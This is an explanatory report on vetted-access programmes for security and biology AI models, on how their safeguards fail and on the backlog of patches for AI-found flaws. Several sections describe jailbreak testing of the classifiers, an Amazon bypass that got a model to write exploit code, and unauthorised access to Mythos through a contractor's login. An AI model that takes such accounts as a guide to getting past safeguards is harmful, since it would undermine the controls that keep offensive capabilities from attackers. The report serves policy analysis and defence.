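| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Some activities remain banned in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference, and any request whose author states a malicious purpose. The last ban only stops people who reveal their intent. The ban on denial-of-service attacks also rules out some legitimate work, since companies sometimes hire testers to simulate them. The program loosens only the cybersecurity filters, so the usual biology filter still applies when a Red Team customer asks about virology.

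The security controls are meant to stop criminals from getting around Anthropic's checks by stealing an approved tester's login. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use an account without a person logging in, and anyone who steals it can use it until it expires. Replacing keys every seven days limits how long a stolen key works. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and ban long-lived keys.

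Anthropic can verify some of applicants' claims better than others. It prefers evidence from public registries and certification bodies, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. For security controls, it mostly relies on the organisation's word, since no software setting can show, for instance, whether an employer ran background checks. Its software does enforce a few rules, such as keeping a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements. A company that exceeds its limit of approved users also loses the extra access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

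If an organisation applies for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic grants the lower tier while it finishes its review. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* added that Anthropic considers an applicant's customers and legal environment, which raises questions of fairness. Former Project Glasswing partners moved into the Specialized tier without reapplying for current models.

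### Three applications

An independent bug hunter, who looks for flaws in companies' software and reports them for a reward, can apply to use Mythos 5.2 as an individual through Anthropic's verification portal. The hunter needs a paid plan and a passport or other physical photo ID, and the portal may also ask for a live selfie. The hunter then describes the work and agrees to the terms, and a decision should come in about two days. If approved, the hunter can use Mythos 5.2 to check whether a suspected flaw is real, although Mythos costs extra on Pro, the cheapest paid plan.

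However, the hunter can't get permission to develop full exploits, because individuals qualify only for Defense Access. This could reduce their earnings, since bounty programmes often pay more for a flaw when the report shows how much damage it could do. The hunter might get around the limit by starting a company, because a testing firm can apply for Red Team Access if it has a recent credit in its own name in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The firm would also need a business or API account and the stricter security controls, and Anthropic warns that meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval.

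To get Red Team Access, for example, a penetration-testing firm with six employees and no CVE credit or industry accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, and employ at least two testers with recognised qualifications in offensive security. It must also provide a statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed. The firm's administrator sends everything in one application and confirms that the firm has the required security controls. The review should take two weeks but may take longer.

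Even after approval, the firm can at first use the model only on its own code and systems, which is of little use to a company that tests other people's. To offer clients a managed service, it has to apply again, explain who will operate Claude and what clients will receive, and name a company officer who takes responsibility. The second review takes about a week. The firm's staff must run the model themselves and check the findings, and clients may receive only the finished work. If the firm starts serving clients before the second approval, Anthropic can remove it from the program.

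Finally, a team at an electricity company with authority to run simulated attacks on the grid might apply for Specialized Access. It has to prove that authority and list the tests it could not carry out with Red Team Access. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access. Anthropic reviews each case in depth with the US government and gives no target date. If the team qualifies for Red Team Access, it can start with that.

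Specialized Access would let up to 25 approved people run riskier tests, but the ban on physical damage would still apply, so the team could not run tests that might break equipment. If the electricity company hired outside testers instead, the testing firm would have to apply and also get approval for client work. A grid operator that mainly wants help with defence could turn to the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic (2026) launched in October. It provides models, on-site engineers and research on threats to the teams protecting such systems.

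### OpenAI's programme, from pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI started earlier, in February 2026, with a pilot launched alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check to reduce interruptions to their security work, and a smaller group could ask for an invitation to use more permissive models. Like Anthropic later, OpenAI sometimes redirected suspicious requests to an older model, which its *Cyber Safety* identifies as GPT-5.2.

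In April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised clear, objective criteria and more automated checks, because it didn't think it should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this with Anthropic's much narrower release of Mythos Preview, and quoted an OpenAI researcher who objected to "picking winners and losers". But OpenAI also released its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a small group first, having trained it specially for security work.

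In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) used a known flaw in React Server Components, a widely used web technology, to show how the access levels differed. Ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit for the flaw. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live sites and tried it on a local test server. The user's prompt contained no proof of permission to attack the site, so this extra help depended on OpenAI having vetted the account holder in advance.

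OpenAI needed special models because it had trained some of the restrictions into the model itself. It can switch off an external filter for one customer, but a model trained to refuse will keep refusing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) measured this with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building an exploit from several flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the public filters on and 2% with the looser safeguards for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained from the same model, completed 95%. These are OpenAI's own figures from its own test, but the difference is so large that the model's training was clearly the main obstacle.

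The Cyber model did better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thought the Cyber model did worse partly because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Sol also did better on a harder exploit test with the standard limit on steps. Customers get a model that refuses less and has some specialised skills, but may be worse for routine defence.

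In August OpenAI also split the programme, by then part of its Daybreak range of security products, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers advanced security testing and includes the Cyber models. From September 1, OpenAI required all individual users to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that makes logins very hard to phish.

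OpenAI has tightened the tiers since then. Both tiers were open to approved individuals at the August launch, but they can now apply only for Blue, although OpenAI notes that some may have Red as an exception. Organisations with Red can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. They must also complete extra security steps, such as listing the internet addresses they will connect from. Blue users now face the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

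This partly reverses the contrast from April, when OpenAI reached more people than Anthropic. OpenAI now offers individuals less relief from safeguards on its newest models. Anthropic lets independent researchers it approves use Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for security work, which is not available to the public. Through OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, the same researchers can get looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra.

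OpenAI has also made it easier to limit access within a company. In June, it told customers to reserve a whole organisation account or workspace for internal security work, but administrators can now enable Daybreak for particular users and projects. The setting is off by default, so even approved users have to turn it on for each request that needs it. A tester who forgets will get the usual refusals, but everyday work doesn't run with loosened safeguards.

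### Programmes for biologists

A penetration tester can show written permission from the system's owner, but a scientist studying a virus has no such owner to ask. For biology, both companies therefore depend heavily on who the scientists are and where they work.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government, gives approved professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards adapted to research and development. The cybersecurity filters stay in place. In August, Anthropic announced that the first participants had enrolled, while other biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models for professional work. Researchers can now apply for the advanced abilities of Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic has published much less detail about the requirements than about those for cybersecurity.

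In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI offers vetted organisations its main models for purposes such as vaccine development, public health and laboratory research. An organisation's stated purpose must fit its mission. The organisation must also confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, and cover certain legal costs if someone uses its access in breach of the terms.

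These terms make the institution responsible for much of the supervision. This seems sensible because a laboratory manager is more likely than OpenAI to notice that an experiment has nothing to do with a researcher's job. But it works only if the institution is well run, so it depends heavily on how carefully OpenAI checks the answers. The company has a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes less restricted access for selected institutions that already have service agreements, after a review of their biosafety and security controls.

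### Access through another company's cloud

Many businesses use AI models through a cloud provider rather than directly from the developer, so the developer may see less of how its models are used. In April, OpenAI gave this reduced visibility as a reason it might limit its permissive models on other companies' platforms.

To link the accounts, Anthropic has the applicant run a command that proves they administer the company's cloud account, then attaches the approved tier to that account. On Google's Agent Platform, the customer must accept an additional safety agreement and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and region. Mythos usually becomes available on these clouds about five business days after approval.

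Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. The Cyber Verification Program requires such review by default, so most Bedrock customers can't use the program there. The exceptions are organisations that Anthropic has already exempted from data retention, probably because it had decided that it could trust them without stored records for people to review. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should eventually let more Bedrock customers join. Until then, Amazon customers can apply through Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that supports all three tiers.

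OpenAI offers both Daybreak tiers on Bedrock, but with older models. Blue customers get GPT-5.6 Sol there and Red customers get GPT-5.6 Cyber, while approved customers who go directly to OpenAI can use GPT-6 Cyber.

### Getting results without using the model

A provider can also share only a model's results, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2's protein predictions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that giving users only a patch or a security alert is much less risky than direct access, which lets a malicious user try to steer the model towards something harmful.

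Claude Security lets a business customer have Mythos scan its own code for flaws, but doesn't give the customer access to Mythos anywhere else. The customer selects the code and receives a list showing each flaw's type, ratings for its severity and the model's confidence, and a suggested fix, which a person has to approve. To work on a fix interactively, the customer uses whichever Claude models it already has.

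Security companies can extend the same approach to their own customers. In June, OpenAI began letting these companies build its models into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare among the partners. These partners can use Blue or Red for client work, but they keep control of the model and review its findings before anyone acts on them. This could help organisations without specialists to run such a model, if they can afford a partner's services.

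Output-only access still carries some risk, because a detailed description of an unfixed flaw is also useful to an attacker. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, but ownership can be hard to establish when companies copy open-source code into their own products. A customer could scan such code and learn about a flaw that affects thousands of other organisations. Output-only access is still safer than direct access, because that customer would have to write the exploit without Mythos.

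Anthropic's rules for outside products follow the same reasoning. It accepts applications for defensive products if data retention is on and customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

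## Does restriction keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them?

Restricting a model keeps its dangerous abilities from attackers until someone gets past the safeguards on the public version, an outsider steals or buys approved access, a thief copies the model itself, or another developer releases a comparable model. The first three mostly help the people who carry them out, while the fourth can help everyone at once. A spy agency could therefore gain these abilities months before an ordinary criminal does.

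### Getting past the safeguards

Anyone who gets past Fable's filters could in principle use the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted Mythos customers. According to a list Anthropic has published, Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block requests that mainly help attackers, such as making ransomware or sabotaging a power grid. They should also block work that is legitimate only with permission, including penetration testing, writing exploits, and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. As a safety margin, they also block a large share of lower-risk requests, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Patching, debugging and other routine defence should get through.

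Because of this margin, a jailbreak can work without giving an attacker anything useful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a particular dangerous task. Universal jailbreaks are the most serious.

Several groups tried to break the filters before the launch. SC Media reported these results from Anthropic's system card:

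| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, but two that worked on specific, simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| The security firm 10a Labs | 20 hours trying to create ransomware, using Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | No success |
| An unnamed outside partner | Single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, sent to the launch version | Fable complied with none |

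These results are good but less reassuring than the totals make them seem. AISI had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak. The public bounty averaged about 100 attempts an hour, so many were probably quick or automated. 10a Labs tested the filters on a weaker model, which might have been worse at making ransomware even without the filters. A criminal group that expects to make money can also spend far longer than 20 hours.

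SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch on June 9, but Anthropic said it was not a real one. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, said it already had 11 bypasses before one made headlines. 0DIN has an interest in showing that such programmes are needed, and we cannot tell from the count alone how dangerous any of the bypasses were.

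The bypass with the greatest consequences came from Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report prompted the June government directive that took the model offline for more than two weeks.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI) could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If this is right, the bypass worked but gave attackers no abilities they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic was judging its own product while trying to get it back on sale, so it had a strong reason to downplay the problem. It did report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards and agreed that they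 were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are easier to notice, though, which is one reason to combine filters with monitoring and bans. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

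*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) is a larger test from outside the company. The researchers used hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get the models to help with 7,826 harmful goals, and had three other models vote on whether each apparent success was genuine. Both models resisted most attacks, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted as they went. The study covered ten categories of harm, so its overall results do not show how well the cybersecurity filters work by themselves.

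Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5 but did not let it test the later Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it wrote that making any model fully resistant is "probably impossible". It tries to make jailbreaks hard to develop and to find the serious ones before criminals do, partly by inviting researchers to report them.

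Anthropic has also proposed scoring the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner can detect the flaw. On this scale, a jailbreak becomes less serious as other companies' models improve, even if the jailbroken model stays the same.

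### Stolen and resold access

Anthropic's vetting of Mythos Preview users failed on April 7, the day the company announced the model, when members of a private group on the chat service Discord gained access to it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location using leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used the contractor's login and kept to harmless tasks. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group had access to Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

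Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group was reportedly still using the model two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic was not yet blocking any requests to Mythos, so a malicious group might have done a lot of harm in those two weeks. But building an exploit is more likely to attract attention than a harmless task, so Anthropic might have caught real attackers sooner.

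Anthropic and OpenAI now apply stricter login rules, which make accounts harder to steal but are less useful against an employee who willingly runs requests for someone else. Leaks become more likely as the programmes grow beyond the first few dozen partners.

Criminals can also buy access. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out the steps of an attack. Security testers originally used many of these tools for authorised work. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller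 passes customers' requests through its own or stolen accounts, so the AI provider doesn't know who is using the model.

One framework, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

Restricting Mythos could not have prevented most of these attacks. Nothing in Martin's account suggests that these resellers were offering it, and the attackers did not need it. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also easy to detect for now, because they make a lot of noise on a network.

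### Theft of the model

Stealing a model's weights would do more lasting damage than using someone else's login. Anthropic can close an account, but a thief with the weights could run the model outside the company's controls, just as anyone can with a downloaded open-weight model.

Vetting customers does not protect the model's weights, which a company has to store securely even if it never sells access. A thief would also need expensive hardware to run such a large model, so theft is probably most useful to governments and well-funded criminal groups. Theft is the hardest of the four failures for outsiders to assess, because these thieves would have good reason to keep it secret. A lack of public reports is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded.

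### How quickly did others catch up?

In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already performed close to Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. By the summer, four closed models had completed the simulation, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best had succeeded in seven of ten attempts.

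AISI has since built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs.

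AISI tested these models with their cybersecurity safeguards turned off. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with the safeguards on, so filters are now the main barrier to ordinary customers using it to break into fairly well-protected networks. A serious jailbreak would therefore matter more than when the strongest models were open only to a few partners.

Security agencies worry more about open-weight models than closed ones because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed frontier models in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well as February's Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus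 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treated the longer tests as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run in a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open models would soon make the same large jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

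At first, it seemed that models with openly released weights might not match the best American models. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. In a test of writing exploits for V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The best models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

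Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that the two models had similar results on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not need a jailbreak. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

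The weights came out about five months after Mythos 5 and seven months after Mythos Preview. On this evidence, the first open-weight model of this class arrived slightly earlier than Anthropic had predicted. Anthropic had also predicted that many companies would have such models, but these tests show that only OpenAI and Moonshot do. Open models' overall lag behind closed ones hasn't changed much, because the closed models have kept improving too.

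It is still unclear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can write exploits as well as Mythos 5. Exploit writing was the skill that most distinguished Mythos Preview from earlier models, and it was one of Kimi K3's main weaknesses in July. The results from simulated networks do not settle this, because a model can do well there by finding and combining known security weaknesses.

### What is a shorter lead worth?

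Defenders cannot start fixing flaws on the first day of a lead. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Defenders spend two months checking the reports and preparing the first fixes, then fix 100 flaws a month. If the lead lasts *L* months, they fix 100 × (*L* − 2) flaws before attackers have an equally good model.

| Lead over open-weight models | Flaws fixed in time | Flaws still open |
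|---|---|---|
| 10 months (top of AISI's range for 2025) | 800 | 200 |
| 8 months (middle of that range) | 600 | 400 |
| 5.5 months (middle of the July 2026 range) | 350 | 650 |
| 4 months (bottom of the July 2026 range) | 200 | 800 |
| 2 months | 0 | 1,000 |

The numbers of flaws and the speed of repair are invented, but they show why the benefit can shrink faster than the lead. When the lead falls by 31%, from eight months to five and a half, the number of flaws fixed in time falls by 42%, because defenders still need two months to get started. Faster repairs could make up for the loss. If defenders fixed 200 flaws a month after the same preparation, they would fix 700 in five and a half months, more than they did in eight months at the slower speed.

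Real attackers would not find every remaining flaw on the day they got the model, and developers keep adding new flaws to their software. Defenders would also have a longer lead over some attackers than others. If a spy agency stole the model after a month, defenders would have fixed nothing in time to stop that agency, even if ordinary criminals had to wait much longer.

### Is a short delay still worth having?

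AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and there is some evidence that defenders used it. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Restricting the best models may have helped, but attackers may also have been slow to adopt the tools. The NCSC reported a rise in attacks two months later.

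The case for delay is stronger if AI helps attackers first. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects it to, because companies cannot yet rely on AI systems to defend a network by themselves. Many flaws also seem to remain unfixed. Serious flaws in PHP, GitLab and other software led people to talk of a "Black October". Late that month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expected the rapid rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. If so, delaying attackers' access to a better model by even one more month could prevent a lot of damage.

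Another view is that restrictions mainly burden people who obey the law. An honest security tester has to submit identity documents, wait for approval and put up with mistaken refusals, while a criminal can download an open model or pay a reseller. Lawfare agreed with warnings that the "genie is out of the bottle", citing Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in January, one to two months after the closed models it was compared with. An independent evaluation found Kimi 2.5 competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws, the abilities Anthropic most wants to restrict.

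The second view is right about most of the attacks that the NCSC described in November. Criminals already have cheap tools for exploiting known weaknesses, so blocking that kind of help in the best closed models mostly inconveniences honest users. Delaying access is more valuable for abilities that only a few closed models have, such as breaking into Zero Energy. Open-weight models will probably catch up on these within four to seven months, according to AISI's estimates. Keeping the same restrictions after that will hinder legitimate users about as much as before but protect far fewer people.

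Providers should therefore loosen particular restrictions as open models gain the same abilities. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 already allows for this, since the company mainly wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Anthropic has since allowed users to search source code for flaws with Fable 5.1, but not to write exploits. The block on exploits is probably still useful unless Kimi K3.1 Pro turns out to be much better at writing them than Kimi K3 was in July.

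## Did early access help defenders?

Early access to Mythos helped defenders find many more flaws than they could fix. Large companies fixed much of what they found in their own software. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, have so far patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them.

### From a flaw to a fix

Finding a flaw is only the first step in protecting users. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, and report it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and test a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

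Finding flaws faster does little if people are already struggling with a later step, such as repairing them. Suppose a project's volunteers can repair ten flaws a month. If a better model finds 500 flaws instead of 50, they will still repair only ten a month, or fewer because they have more reports to read. They might at least fix the most dangerous flaws first, but only if the danger ratings in the reports are correct.

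The last step can fail even when the others go well. On July 17, WordPress's developers released a patch for a flaw in the website software that let strangers take over a site. Searchlight Cyber (2026), whose researcher had found the flaw, reported that many sites updated automatically but millions stayed vulnerable. A patch also shows attackers what was wrong with the old version. Brandefense (2026) estimated that a working exploit was public within six hours.

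### What the partners found

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

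Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired. There were some indirect signs of progress. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own patch numbers to keep growing. The partners' repairs may be the project's greatest benefit, but they are the hardest to check because companies often fix their software without announcing it. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project.

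Firefox is the best-documented success. Mozilla, which makes the browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. A few months earlier, the public model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

The better model was probably not the only reason for the increase. Mozilla's *Security Articles* credits Mythos Preview "and other AI models", and Mozilla's engineers had also gained practice with such tools. Still, the engineers fixed all 271 flaws, which is what early access was meant to achieve. Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code, and it can send updates straight to its users.

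### The backlog in open source

Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May the scans had produced reports of 23,019 possible flaws, with 6,202 rated high or critical severity by the model. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% of those they checked as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

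Some of the vulnerabilities were very serious. Mythos Preview built an exploit for one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. The exploit would let an attacker run a convincing fake bank website. The maintainers have since patched the vulnerability.

Claude's severity ratings have looked less reliable as more results have come in, so volunteers who have to choose what to fix first cannot rely on them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% that rating. Reviewers in April had agreed with Claude far more often, but on a small sample.

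The table compares totals from May and November. The May totals come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list, and the November totals come from Anthropic (2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
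| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, Anthropic sent maintainers roughly 650 reports a month, and maintainers patched about 100 a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the other 4,458. Some of those reports are wrong or trivial, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an advisory. But even if half the reports needed no patch, the backlog would last nearly two years, far longer than the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones.

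Reports of flaws also get held up before they reach the maintainers. By November, outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 after such a review. It had sent another 3,225 directly, without waiting for a review, and warned that they might include false alarms. Duplicates and flaws already reported directly may explain part of the gap. Delays can make a report redundant, as in 18 cases Garrity found where someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

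Critics have sometimes made the repair record look even worse than it is. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. Those numbers come from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, which is separate from the dashboard that gives the totals, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The dashboard's count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 between VulnCheck's two audits, which is still far below the number discovered.

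In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected more broadly that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but that doesn't explain why its two public records are so hard to reconcile. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His denial is too strong, although Mythos's advantage is clearer in writing exploits than in finding flaws.

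### Help for the people doing the repairs

Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from other people. Anthropic said a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks to patch on average, but this figure presumably excludes the many bugs that were still unpatched.

Anthropic has offered far more in usage credits than in cash. Besides the credits for Mythos Preview, it donated $2.5 million to two open-source security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August, it added the Defender Advantage Fund, which provides $35 million in credits to organisations that help maintainers. Anthropic says the fund will support repairs in widely used projects, automated scanning and patching that other projects can copy, and designs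 that resist whole classes of attack. The fund began with a few large pilot grants.

Credits can help if a model writes good patches as well as reports, but they don't pay a volunteer to decide whether a patch might break something. OpenAI's rival programme, *Patch the Planet*, focuses more on this problem. OpenAI says engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce each flaw, remove duplicates and reassess its severity before they contact a maintainer, and that they also write patches.

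In October, Anthropic also introduced OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed bug reports to open-source projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers don't have to wait for outside reviewers, but they have to do more of the checking themselves. VulnCheck found that curl's maintainers had judged 19 of 34 published reports not to be vulnerabilities. The service is easier to defend because it is optional, but a small project may not know how much work it is taking on.

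Large projects can handle more flaws. TechSpot (2026) reported that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, were fixing nearly 2,000 catalogued flaws per release, up from about 500 for several years. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* describes the developers as overwhelmed. But they have quadrupled their output, so the repair bottleneck is less severe in some projects than in others.

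### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders rushed to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. On some common setups, a single request could trigger PHP2Shell before the website's own software started.

People had known about part of the problem for years. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) writes that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024 that stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, Ferreira (2026) reports that the maintainers already knew of the issue.

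In August 2026, during an audit funded by OpenAI, the security firm Calif found the first critical flaw with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and built working attacks. Some weeks later, Google's security company Wiz independently found both flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used only generally available models and thought its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. Approved testers can sometimes use such models with looser safeguards, so this doesn't prove that anyone could have done the same.

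The case shows that defenders also need to write exploits, because a bug that looks harmless can go unfixed for years and a working exploit shows that it is urgent. Restrictions on exploit writing therefore make it harder for unapproved defenders to get a serious flaw fixed.

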